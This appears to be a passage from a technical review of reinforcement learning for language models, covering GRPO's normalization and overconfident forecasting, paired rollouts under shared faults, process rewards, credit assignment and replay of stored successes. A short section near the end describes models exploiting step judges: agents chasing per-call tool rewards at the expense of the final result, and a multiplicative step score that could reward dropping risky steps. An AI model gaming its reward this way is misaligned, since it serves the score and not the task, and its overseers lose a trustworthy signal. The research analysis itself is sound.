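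The table compares GRPO with PPO and with the leave-one-out method, which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts. Neither alternative divides by the group's standard deviation. The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency, after sorting predictions into ten bins:

| Method | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
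|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

In the simulation, a GRPO forecast of 99% was right about 75% of the time. Accuracy hardly changed because it depends only on which side of 50% a prediction falls, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would miss this overconfidence.

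Clipping, which Shao and colleagues blamed for the drift under random rewards, made almost no difference here. The gene result may overstate the harm in practice, because Bereket and Leskovec evaluated GRPO at the same late step as the other methods. GRPO's reward on validation data had started to fall much earlier, so a developer watching it could have stopped training sooner.

### Forecasts of real events

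Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, saw the same pattern on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions, supplied news headlines from before each forecast, and used the Brier score as the reward. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%.

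Some events are nearly certain, so an extreme forecast can be right. But the model trained with standard GRPO also gave extreme forecasts when its reasoning expressed doubt. In one answer it wrote, "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1."

Removing the division made some answers switch between English and Chinese or break off into gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such answers and trained on another 100,000 generated questions. The resulting model had a Brier score of 0.192 on 1,265 later questions, compared with 0.215 before training and 0.151 for the market's prices.

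A more controlled test comes from Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*. Their AlphaBet system trains a language model, GLM-4.5-Air, to search an archive of dated news articles and then forecast events with two or more possible outcomes. They trained it with and without the division, keeping everything else the same, and repeated the comparison with a different reward. Before training, the model's Brier score was 0.731 on a scale from 0 to 2. These are the scores after 39 training steps:

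| Reward used in training | Brier score with division | Brier score without division |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

Training with the division made the forecasts worse than they were at the start. Formatting accounts for roughly half of the gap in the first row. The model trained with the division gave 121 unusable answers out of 3,188, compared with 3 for the other model, and each counted as the worst possible forecast. In the second row, the two models had similar numbers of unusable answers, so formatting affects that comparison less. Among usable forecasts, the difference in how often the top choice was right was not statistically significant under either reward.

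Ye and colleagues also extended the theory to more than two outcomes. If outcome $k$ has true probability $q_k$, and the rewards have standard deviation $\sigma_k$ when it occurs, a large group favors reporting:

$$\tilde q_k = \frac{q_k/\sigma_k}{\sum_j q_j/\sigma_j}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation can distort a forecast without making it overconfident. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the standard deviations are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Training then favors a report of about 42%, 25% and 33%, which is flatter than the truth and puts the least likely outcome in second place. In Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, however, the forecasts became too extreme. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning*, a method from October 2026, also leaves out the division and cites their finding.

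### How overconfidence differs from lock-in

This overconfidence is related to lock-in but is a different failure. In lock-in, trying the better option more often would expose the mistake. With GRPO's division, more exploration or data doesn't help. A model can often report the right probability and still learn to abandon it, because the average update moves the model away from that probability. The error can also arise without early lucky outcomes, and in the simulation it affected every category in the same way.

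One failure can still lead to the other. Once every prediction in a group is 99%, all the rewards are equal, so the group produces no update. Removing the division then would not help the model until it tried some lower forecasts again.

Overconfidence also has causes besides normalization. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) traces it to rewarding whole responses for being correct, which can lead a model to concentrate on a single answer. This cause remains even if a developer removes the division step from normalization.

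### Whether to keep the division

With ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, the division mainly changes how much weight each prompt gets. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the result for large groups. If a prompt's success rate is $p$, training follows the slope of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the slope of $p$, which multiplies the prompt's update by:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

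The factor is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%. The strategy with the highest success rate on a prompt still has the highest average advantage. But advantages on a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time are scaled up about five times as much as on one it solves half the time, whether the rare successes come from skill or luck.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different problem when scores are continuous and noisy. Suppose eight essays are equally good and a grader's random errors spread their scores by 0.01. The division turns those errors into advantages as large as those from real differences in quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both quality and variety when a learned model supplied the rewards, but had little effect when rewards were sparse and free of noise.

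*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly seen the division stabilize training. *GDPO* (2026) trained small models to call software tools, with separate rewards for correct calls and correct format. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used the right format 76% of the time with standard GRPO and 0% without the division. On school maths problems, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found almost no difference for a 1-billion-parameter model, though the runs lasted only 80 steps. The case for removing the division is therefore strongest when the reward is a score for a probability.

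### Giving every rollout the same conditions

Even without the division, a rollout can still earn a higher reward because it met fewer faults. Sakib tested paired rollouts as a way to prevent this. All the rollouts from a prompt face the same random events, such as the same failed database update, but the model still samples actions independently for each rollout. The next group of rollouts faces new events.

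Suppose half of all runs have an outage. A careful strategy succeeds 50% of the time during an outage and always succeeds otherwise. A careless one succeeds 10% of the time during an outage and 90% otherwise. Comparing one rollout of each gives:

| | Separate conditions | Shared conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Careful strategy wins | 37.5% | 27.5% |
| Careless strategy wins | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Tie | 50% | 70% |

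The careful strategy leads by an average of 25 percentage points in both columns. But with shared randomness, the careless strategy wins a fifth as often, because it can no longer win by avoiding an outage that the careful strategy had to face.

In general, the variance of the difference between two rollouts' rewards is:

$$\text{separate: } 2(\sigma^2_{\text{env}}+\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}), \qquad \text{shared: } 2\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$$

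Pairing removes the environment variance and leaves the policy variance, so the total variance falls by a fraction equal to the luck share. In the first section's example, the luck share was 0.375, so the variance drops from 0.48 to 0.30.

Simulation researchers have long used this method, which they call common random numbers. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, applies it to comparisons between learning systems and finds that it helps when circumstances that favor one system tend to favor the other. *FlowCred* (2026) uses it in training for video generation, comparing different prompts under the same random seeds. Rollouts from a single policy always meet Sharma's condition, at least on average, because an event that lowers the policy's success rate lowers it for every rollout in the group.

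Rollouts that start from the same random seed can still get different random draws for the same event. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) explains that a seed fixes the sequence of random numbers but not which event uses each one. If one rollout makes an extra tool call, that call uses up a number, and every later event gets a different number from its counterpart in the other rollouts. Sakib instead ties each draw to a particular event, such as the second attempt to refund a certain order, so any rollout that makes that attempt gets the same draw, whatever it did before.

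### Better comparisons but noisier updates

Less noise in the rewards doesn't guarantee less noise in the gradient. In Sakib's counterexample, the policy chooses equally often between two actions. One always succeeds and the other always fails, but the grader wrongly fails 10% of the successes. In groups of eight, sharing the grader's errors reduces the variance of reward differences by 9%, from 0.495 to 0.450, but the variance of the gradient more than doubles, from 0.0026 to 0.0058.

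Shared errors make the gradient noisier because every success in this example is the same action and pushes the policy in the same direction. When errors are independent, the grader rarely marks more than one success in a group as a failure, and the remaining successes still produce most of the correct update. When errors are shared, the grader marks every success as a failure in one group in ten, and those groups produce no update.

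For errors of this kind, where the grader fails some good attempts but never passes bad ones, Sakib derives an exact condition. Let $g$ be the group's update with a perfect grader. For rollout $i$, $S_i$ is the direction that makes it more likely, and $\bar S$ is the group's average direction. Without the division by the standard deviation, pairing reduces the gradient variance only if:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g\|^2 \;<\; \frac{1}{G^2}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{successes}} \|S_i-\bar S\|^2$$

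The right-hand side measures how much the successful rollouts differ from the group average. In the counterexample, the left side is 0.050 and the right side is 0.014. Language-model rollouts are long and varied, which should favor pairing. In Sakib's agent, the left side was only 19% to 27% of the right.

### False differences between correct answers

Pairing helps most clearly when every rollout in a group is correct. Such a group should leave the policy unchanged, but grading errors can create differences that don't exist. If a grader independently fails 5% of correct attempts, the chance that a group of eight shows both passes and failures is:

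$$1 - 0.95^8 - 0.05^8 \approx 0.34$$

The subtracted terms are the chances that all eight pass and that all eight fail. So 34% of these groups produce an update based entirely on grading errors. At an error rate of 2% the figure is 15%, and at 10% it is 57%.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes each false difference larger. If the grader wrongly fails one of eight correct rollouts, that rollout has an advantage of −0.875 and the other seven have +0.125. After division, these become −2.47 and +0.35. Training then pushes against the correct rollout more than twice as hard as against a failure in an evenly split group, which has a normalized advantage of −0.94.

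If all eight rollouts share the grader's random draw, they pass or fail together and the false differences disappear. In training with a 10% error rate, false differences appeared in 2,080 of 3,726 all-correct groups without a shared draw and in none of 3,989 with one. Sharing the draw can't correct a wrong answer key, because that error is already the same for every rollout.

### An agent that works with unreliable tools

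Sakib then tested pairing on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model in the simulated back office from the first section. The agent had thirteen tools for tasks such as changing an address, refunding an order or reserving stock. It succeeded only if the final records exactly matched the correct ones. As before, one in four eligible tool calls had a fault, such as a brief failure, a lasting outage, a rate limit, an outdated record or a shortened list.

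Each run had 100 updates, with eight rollouts for each of 24 tasks per update. Sakib trained three pairs of runs, one with shared faults and one with separate faults, and both runs in a pair saw the same tasks in the same order. The middle columns below give success on 200 test tasks with faults. The last column compares average success on validation tasks over the course of training, in percentage points:

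| Seed | Shared faults | Separate faults | Final difference | Difference during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.4% | 61.4% | +4.0 | +5.4 |
| 1 | 64.1% | 63.1% | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 71.0% | 60.8% | +10.2 | +5.9 |
| Mean | 66.8% | 61.8% | +5.1 | +3.7 |

Sakib had set the main test in advance, after one pilot run. The average difference during training had to be at least 3 points, and every seed had to show a gain. The average was high enough, but the difference for seed 1 was slightly negative, so pairing failed the test. The 95% interval for the average ran from −0.4 to +7.8 points.

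Another experiment replaced tool faults with a 10% rate of grading errors, and it missed the same criterion by a wider margin. The average difference during training was 0.3 points, with an interval from −2.9 to +3.3. Measured without grading errors, final success was 89.4% with pairing and 88.0% when runs were not paired. Repeating one of these runs on different hardware changed its average by 5 points, so three seeds are too few to detect a small benefit.

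The evidence on gradient noise is stronger. Sakib measured it at eight checkpoints from the runs with tool faults, before dividing by the standard deviation. Pairing reduced the variance by 40% to 63% for tool faults and by 21% to 30% for grading errors. To match the reductions for tool faults, training with separate faults would need 1.7 to 2.7 times as many groups per update. A second measure included the division, which made it closer to the update used in training. Its results for tool faults were less consistent, ranging from 63% lower variance to 4% higher.

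Less noise didn't reliably lead to faster learning. The seed 1 run showed no gain during training, even though its gradient variance under tool faults was up to 63% lower with pairing. Six of the eight checkpoints, including the starting model, came from that run.

One possible reason is that pairing leaves many groups with no differences in reward to compare. In between 52% and 54% of the groups with shared faults, every rollout got the same reward, compared with about 13% of the groups with separate faults. A shared outage can make all eight rollouts fail, and easy conditions can let all eight succeed. Pairing also reduces the number of sets of faults in each update from 192 to 24. The paired agents still did about 2 points better on two types of fault they hadn't seen in training, so the loss of variety did no obvious harm.

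Lock-in starts when chance rewards a poor strategy, and pairing makes that less likely. A careless rollout can no longer score higher than a careful one just because it avoided a fault that the careful one hit. It can still score higher through lucky sampling of its own actions, or because a shortcut happens to give the right answer. Sakib measured success rates and gradient noise, not whether poor strategies persisted, so the effect of pairing on lock-in is untested.

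### When the world can't be rerun

Pairing requires control over the random events. A simulator can repeat the same database fault for eight rollouts, but nobody can rerun an election.

Forecasts of the same election are already paired in the sense that they share its result, but that result may be unusual. If an event with a 10% chance happens, a forecast of 60% scores better than the correct forecast of 10%. The trainer can't draw another result for the same event, so correcting this ranking requires results from other events.

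GRPO's division by the standard deviation also does so much harm here because every forecast in a group shares one result. If each forecast in a large group had its own independent result, every group would contain about the same mixture of results and have about the same standard deviation. Dividing by it would change the size of the update but not its direction. With a single shared result, the standard deviation depends on what happened, which creates the bias toward overconfidence. Sakib's proof that pairing leaves the average update unchanged applies only without the division, although the difference was tiny in the two-action example.

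Training on the same events again doesn't add new outcomes. Turtel and colleagues showed each question to the model only once, in chronological order, because repeated passes taught it what had happened instead of how to forecast. Ye and colleagues got more from each event by asking for forecasts on several dates before the result. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks and improved the Brier score to 0.626, from 0.668 with one date per event. But all the forecasts for an event are still scored against the same result, so one surprise affects all of them.

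A developer can sometimes control part of the environment. AlphaBet's agent searches stored articles, so two rollouts that make the same search on the same date get the same results, even though the event itself can't be repeated. Recording a live service's responses could help similarly, but only for requests that have already been made. If an agent chooses its own laboratory experiments, each one brings new measurement noise, and the only way to find out whether a good result was luck is to pay to repeat the experiment.

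## Process rewards

Repeating an experiment can show whether a good result was luck, but examining how the result came about often takes fewer resources. A process reward is a score for an individual step in a rollout, such as a line of algebra or a tool call. Developers can add it to the outcome reward or use it alone.

Suppose an agent can save a backup before a risky database update. It completes the task 95% of the time with a backup and 75% of the time without one. If the reward depends only on the outcome, every successful run earns 1, whether or not the agent saved a backup. If a judge adds a point for saving the backup, a successful run earns 2 with a backup and 1 without. The average gap between the strategies grows from 0.2 to 1.2, and a successful run without a backup earns no more than a failed run with one. Process rewards therefore address the first premise of the lock-in argument,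 that chance can reward a poor strategy.

### Where step scores come from

Developers use the name "process reward" for scores from very different sources:

| Source of the score | Example | How luck gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment of the step itself | A person or a model marks a line of algebra as wrong | Only if the result influences the judge |
| Value estimate | Six of ten continuations from this point succeed | Chance affects how each continuation ends |
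| Resemblance to past successes | The step is common in successful rollouts and rare in failed ones | Chance helped decide which rollouts succeeded |

A judgment can be independent of luck if the judge makes it before anyone knows the result. Judges who know the result may be influenced by it, as Dillon and Tinsley found with near misses.

Value estimates are based on outcomes, so luck in the outcomes affects the estimates. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists several systems, including Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, that label steps automatically by sampling in this way. In the database example, four continuations without a backup have a 32% chance of all succeeding, which would make skipping the backup look perfectly safe. A hundred continuations would give an estimate close to 75%. But if the continuations start after the risky update has succeeded,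 the estimate won't include the risk of that update, however many are sampled.

More sampling also doesn't reveal the error when a wrong step keeps leading to the right outcome by coincidence, so the wrong step in the red shirt example would get a high value. More generally, *The Critical Horizon* (2026) states that under outcome supervision, any test of whether a step was correct can only use differences in outcomes.

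### Step labels in maths

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on school maths problems. They repeatedly sampled solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model, selected good ones and fine-tuned the model on them. Some versions started from a prompt with five worked examples, others from a model already fine-tuned on human solutions. For each version, people then checked the steps of 200 solutions that had reached the right answer:

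| Starting point | How training selected solutions | Right answers with a wrong step | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Right final answer | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Five examples | Reward model trained on final answers | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| Human solutions | Right final answer | 3.7% | 14.2% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 3.8% | 12.9% |

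In every row, a reward model also chose the final solution from 96 samples.

Uesato and colleagues emphasize the gap between 12.4% and 3.8%, but the versions with these error rates had different starting points. Among the versions that started from human solutions, the selection method barely changed the share of solutions with a wrong step. Imitating good solutions may therefore explain more of the gap than step rewards do. The error rates are also uncertain, since the 12.4% would be 2.1% if both raters had to find a mistake and 22.8% if one were enough.

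Surprisingly, the reward model trained on final answers agreed with human step labels more often (85%) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model could recognize a sound step more easily than it could work out the answer. They caution that this may be specific to maths, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. So a reward model trained on outcomes can learn to give low scores to lucky mistakes when they are rare and varied. But it would probably rate a shortcut that regularly reached the right answer as a sound step.

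In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels for individual solution steps on harder problems and trained a reward model on them. Given many solutions to each of 500 test problems, the model picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems. On recent science and maths exams it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

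The two reward models had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They used their large step-trained model in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label. Labels based only on the final answer worked worst. Labels from the large model for each whole solution worked better, because they could mark a solution wrong if it reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. Labels for each step worked best, because they also showed where a solution went wrong.

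These experiments show that step labels produce better judges. Lightman and colleagues did not use the judges to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they did not test whether step rewards keep training from reinforcing a strategy that succeeded by chance.

### Mistakes inside successful rollouts

Outcome rewards reinforce the wrong steps in a successful rollout along with the right ones, as Karpathy complained. *CLEANER* (Xu, Chen and Li, 2026) tackles this problem in agents that write and run Python code. These agents' programs often crash before a corrected version leads to the right answer.

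The method edits the rollout before the update. When code crashes, the model gets a few attempts to repair it, and a repair that runs replaces the failed code in the training record. If the two programs are similar, the original reasoning stays, since the error was probably a slip. Otherwise, the reasoning that came with the repair replaces the original reasoning. The system then recalculates how likely the model was to write the repaired code without having seen the error message.

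After 250 updates, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 67.1% on the 2025 AIME maths competition, compared with 59.4% after ordinary training. On a programming test it scored 54.9% instead of 49.5%, though the gain was only 0.2 points on the newest version of that test.

This blocks the second premise, that the update makes a poor strategy more likely, but only when the mistake makes the code crash. Code that runs but calculates the wrong thing stays in the rollout, as does a lucky guess. The edited rollouts also make it look as if the model succeeded at the first attempt when it didn't, so it could get little practice in fixing errors. For this reason, Xu and colleagues left 30% of the rollouts unedited for a 7-billion-parameter model.

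Bad reasoning is harder to detect when a good action follows it. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) trained small models on tasks such as Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and asked them to write out their reasoning before each move. Some models described situations that didn't match the board and still earned high rewards. Across 200 training updates, the average length of their reasoning on Sokoban fell from 307 tokens to 90. Models trained without written reasoning did about as well on that puzzle.

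Wang and colleagues presume that success-only rewards fail to separate coherent reasoning from trial and error, but didn't test this explanation. A follow-up, *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), points to another cause. It found reasoning that looked varied but was nearly the same whatever the task. When rollouts from a prompt earn similar rewards, the task provides a weak training signal. Other terms in the update, such as the KL penalty, then dominate and erase the differences in reasoning between prompts.

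The proposed remedy is to train on the prompts whose rewards vary most. This requires no step scores, and it improved results on several kinds of task. With noisy outcomes, however, high variance can also come from luck. If a task succeeds half the time whatever the agent does, its right-or-wrong reward has the largest possible variance, so this filter would keep the task.

### Rewarding resemblance to past successes

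Robots often get a reward only when they finish a task, which makes learning slow. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, add a bonus for steps that resemble those in earlier successes. For action $a$ in situation $s$ at step $h$, the reward is:

$$r_h(s,a) = r^{\text{out}}(s) + \lambda\,\text{clip}_\beta\!\left(\log\frac{w_h^+(s,a)}{w_h^-(s,a)}\right)$$

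Here $r^{\text{out}}$ is the outcome reward, and $w_h^+$ and $w_h^-$ are the frequencies of this step among past successes and past failures. Clipping keeps the logarithm of their ratio between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the bonus. In practice, a classifier trained to tell successful episodes from failed ones estimates the ratio.

Tsao and colleagues prove that a policy that maximizes this reward also maximizes the outcome reward, whatever past episodes the bonus is based on. The proof assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so if a step has led to success once, the agent can succeed from it again.

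Luck breaks this reasoning. Take strategies A and B, which succeed 50% and 60% of the time, and suppose that the record contains one attempt at each. A succeeded and B failed. Counting only the bonus for the choice itself, the expected rewards are:

$$\text{A: } 0.5 + \lambda\beta, \qquad \text{B: } 0.6 - \lambda\beta$$

The worse strategy now has the higher reward whenever $\lambda\beta$ is above 0.05. A's later failures will enter the record and shrink its bonus. But B keeps the largest possible penalty until the agent tries it again and succeeds, much as in the hot stove effect. In the version with simple counts, a step that the agent has never tried gets the same penalty. So with noisy outcomes, the method could make it more likely that the learner tries better alternatives less (the third premise) and that later results don't undo the error (the fourth).

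Tsao and colleagues found that the method made training about twice as fast for one large robot-control model and also helped on real robots, which aren't perfectly predictable. These results are good evidence that it tolerates some randomness. But a robot arm that repeats a grasp usually gets a similar result, so their tasks are a mild test of what happens when luck decides many outcomes.

### Passing credit backward

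Organizations also have to judge early steps whose results arrive much later. In a factory, the workers at the last station may notice that a product is easier to finish if some parts are still loose, and tell the workers at the station before theirs. *From T-Mazes to Labyrinths* (Denrell, Fang and Levinthal, 2004) models how such knowledge spreads.

Their simulated organization searches among 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no choices, and only one combination pays. It can change one choice at a time. For each move, it keeps an estimate $Q$ of how useful the move is, and updates it with:

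$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[R + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\big]$$

$R$ is the immediate reward, $Q(s',a')$ is the estimate for the best move from the new position, $\alpha = 0.2$ is the learning rate and $\gamma = 0.9$ reduces the credit for rewards further away. If the reward is 1, the first success raises the estimate for the final move from 0 to 0.2. When a later search reaches the same position, the move that led there gets 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.036, even though it earned no immediate reward. Repeated searches spread the estimates backward from the goal along the route.

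The first search took more than 1,000 moves on average. After 100 searches, the organization needed about 22 moves, compared with 192 if it credited only moves that brought an immediate reward.

Denrell and colleagues then let the organization credit the last 30 moves after each success. It improved faster at first but ended up slower than with one-step credit, because most of those moves had been part of a random walk. They describe this learning as mostly superstitious. The useless moves can persist because the organization always picks the move with the highest estimate, and any move that has received credit has a higher estimate than an untried one, which is at zero.

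GRPO usually credits every step in a rollout equally, which resembles crediting many moves back, though its baseline also lets failures count against a useless step. Judging by the model, step-by-step value estimates can prevent some of the accidental credit behind the second premise. But the model has no random payoffs. If a lucky result made a position's estimate too high, the same rule would pass that error back to earlier moves.

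### Finding the decisions that mattered

Training with step scores usually assumes that the scores identify the steps that affected the result. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) tested this assumption in ALFWorld, a household-task text game that can be restarted from any point. At each decision in 50 episodes, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model tried its original action and four alternatives at least three times each. The difference in average success measured how much the original decision mattered. Only 30.5% of the decisions had a measurable effect.

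Zhang compared these measurements with three signals:

- **Judge:** a larger model's score for each step.
- **Hindsight:** how probable the model finds the action once it knows how the episode ended, a method from *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).
- **Confidence:** how sure the model was when it acted.

None of the scoring methods did better than chance at identifying the decisions that mattered. Within an episode, the median rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects was 0.11 for the judge and 0.02 for hindsight, and neither was distinguishable from the correlation obtained by shuffling the scores. The judge did slightly better at the simpler task of saying whether a decision was among the better or worse ones in its episode, agreeing with the measured effects 60% of the time.

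The hindsight scores mostly reflected the probability the model had already assigned to each action, with a rank correlation of 0.75. This is a particular concern for lock-in because a score that rises with the model's confidence rewards its existing habits, which would strengthen the second premise instead of weakening it.

The measurements were also noisy. With so few repetitions, most of the decisions recorded as having no effect could have changed the chance of success by as much as 63 percentage points. When Zhang compared two independent sets of replays, their rankings correlated at only 0.33, so even a perfect signal would have matched them only loosely. The audit also measured how much each decision influenced the outcome, not how good the decision was. A judge may be right that skipping a backup was a bad decision even in a run where it made no difference.

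Another experiment in ALFWorld had more favourable results. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a score for each decision to balance credit for the whole episode against credit for the step. The trained agent succeeded 96.9% of the time, compared with 85.9% when it received only whole-episode credit. Shuffling the scores within each episode lowered success to 88.5%, so most of the benefit depended on matching each score to its step. Zhang tested different signals, and a score may help training even if it ranks some decisions incorrectly.

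### When the step judge is wrong

A judge that evaluates steps directly avoids the luck in outcomes but makes its own errors. According to *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), benchmarks show that even strong judges struggle to find the step where a solution first goes wrong. A reference solution makes this easier. In *InT* (2026), a model compares its failed reasoning with a human-written solution, finds the point where it went wrong and proposes a better step. But many tasks have no reference solution, and even when one exists, a good strategy may look nothing like it.

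Judging individual steps is riskiest for unusual strategies. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design, where measuring a finished layout's power use is straightforward but judging each design decision takes detailed expertise. A judge who marks down unfamiliar steps could make training abandon a better method before its results show its value, in which case the step reward would cause the kind of lock-in it was supposed to prevent.

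A model can also learn to exploit the judge. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which rewards for individual tool calls led agents to pursue those rewards at the expense of the final result. The reward model of Lightman and colleagues could also be exploited, because it scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps at 95% each give a score of 60%, while five give 77%. Training on this score could therefore encourage a model to write fewer steps and leave out the ones most likely to be wrong.

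Keeping the outcome reward alongside the step reward limits this kind of exploitation, but it also lets some luck back in.

### How much outcomes can reveal

Much of the information in step scores may be recoverable from outcomes alone. If rollouts with a backup succeed 20 percentage points more often than similar rollouts without one, a regression on enough rollouts will assign the backup a value of about 0.2, even though nobody has judged that step.

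Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a general result of this kind. They fit a reward to each step so that the sums match the recorded totals. If $J(\pi)$ is the true average reward of policy $\pi$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ is the average under the fitted rewards, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, up to a constant factor:

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \ \lesssim\ H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

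$H$ is the number of steps in a rollout, $n$ is the number of rollouts and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The coverage measure $C$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes a given step in a given situation and how often that happens in the data. Outcome supervision therefore needs more data than step supervision by at most a factor polynomial in $H$. Many researchers had expected an exponential factor.

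This weakens the case for paying people to label steps, and it counts against the fourth premise, since enough varied outcomes can expose a poor strategy. But the theorem assumes the outcome is the exact sum of the true step rewards. A program that moves the person in the red shirt breaks this assumption, because it receives the full reward despite a wrong step.

The result also depends on coverage. If a better policy takes a step in half its rollouts but only one in 1,000 rollouts in the data contains it, $C$ is at least 500, and the bound requires at least 500 times as many rollouts as with $C = 1$. If the step is missing from the data, the bound gives no guarantee. Jia and colleagues analyze existing data, whereas a model in training produces its own. Under the third premise, the model takes the better step less often as training continues, so coverage gets worse. A step judge has the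 same limitation, because it can reward a good step only if the model takes it.

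## Replay of past attempts and lessons stored in memory

Replay means training again on stored rollouts from earlier in training, so a model can learn more than once from a good step that it rarely takes. Small groups of rollouts usually miss a rare strategy, and in the simulation by Li and colleagues, strategies that had become rare seldom recovered. If the developer stores one success, the model can train on that strategy at every update. But the stored success may have been due to chance, in which case replay repeatedly reinforces the strategy because of a single lucky outcome.

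### One success counted ten times

Suppose a learner tries a strategy once and it succeeds. The strategy is equally likely to be A, which succeeds 50% of the time, or B, which succeeds 60% of the time. A success is 1.2 times as likely from B, so the chance that the strategy is B rises from 50% to 55%. If the learner counts the same success ten times, the odds in favor of B become $1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$ to 1, or an 86% chance, although the single attempt only justifies 55%.

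Repetition has a similar effect on a policy gradient, although the method doesn't estimate such chances. Suppose a single parameter, the log-odds of using A, starts at zero, with a learning rate of 1 and an advantage of +0.5 for a success. One update on a successful rollout that used A raises the probability of A from 50% to 56%. Ten updates on the same rollout raise it to about 83%.

Ten fresh attempts at A would produce five successes and five failures on average. With a baseline of 0.5, their advantages would roughly cancel. Only ten successes in a row would push A as far as the replayed rollout does, and that happens about once in 1,000 sets of ten.

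Rerunning the strategy under new random conditions takes more work than replaying the stored result, but it can show that the success was luck. If a strategy works only 10% of the time, there is a 66% chance that four reruns will all fail, whereas replaying a stored success four times just repeats the same success. The guarantee that comes from sampling every option depends on new results, so replay can't replace it.

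A developer can easily rerun a program, but an agent's stored actions are harder to replay because later ones depend on what happened earlier in the rollout. If a database update fails this time, the stored next step may make no sense, and the developer has to get the model to attempt the task again with the same strategy. Even that won't expose a coincidence like the red shirt unless the scene also changes.

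### Storing programs that gave the right answer

Liang, Berant and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Symbolic Machines*, trained a model to turn questions into programs that query a large database of facts. For each question, the system searched for programs, stored the one with the highest score and trained the model to reproduce it. If two programs tied, it kept the shorter one.

The stored program could give the right answer by accident. If someone was born and died in the same city, a program that looks up the place of birth also correctly answers a question about the place of death. Since that program already has a perfect score, the correct program replaces it only if it is shorter. After each search, the model trains on the stored programs for 20 passes.

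Storing programs was still very useful. On validation questions, policy gradient alone reached an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 47.8, while training only on stored programs reached 60.1. A combination of the two reached 67.2. It gave the stored program at least a tenth of the weight in each policy gradient update and, unlike training on stored programs alone, also let the model learn from programs that failed.

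The researchers restarted the model from random parameters before the combined stage, because when they continued from the model trained on stored programs, it seemed to get stuck at a worse result. This is consistent with lock-in, although they didn't test whether accidental successes were the cause. On about 20% of validation questions, the final model found a high-scoring program but didn't rank it first, which the researchers attribute largely to overfitting or spurious programs.

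Liang, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Memory Augmented Policy Optimization for Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing*, changed how much weight stored programs receive. With equal weights, a model might learn to answer "what is two times two" with 2 + 2 as readily as with 2 × 2. Their method instead weights each stored program by its probability under the current policy. If $\pi_{\mathcal{B}}$ is the total probability of the programs in memory, the expected reward splits into two parts:

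$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \pi_{\mathcal{B}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{in memory}}[R] + (1-\pi_{\mathcal{B}})\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outside memory}}[R]$$

Training computes or samples the first part from memory and estimates the second from fresh samples. This reduces noise without changing the average update. However, an untrained model gives the stored programs almost no probability, so they would have little effect on training. The method therefore sets a minimum for $\pi_{\mathcal{B}}$, which biases early updates but has no effect once the stored programs become likely. On questions about Wikipedia tables, accuracy was 42.3% with the minimum and below 10% without it. It was 36.8% when every stored program had equal weight.

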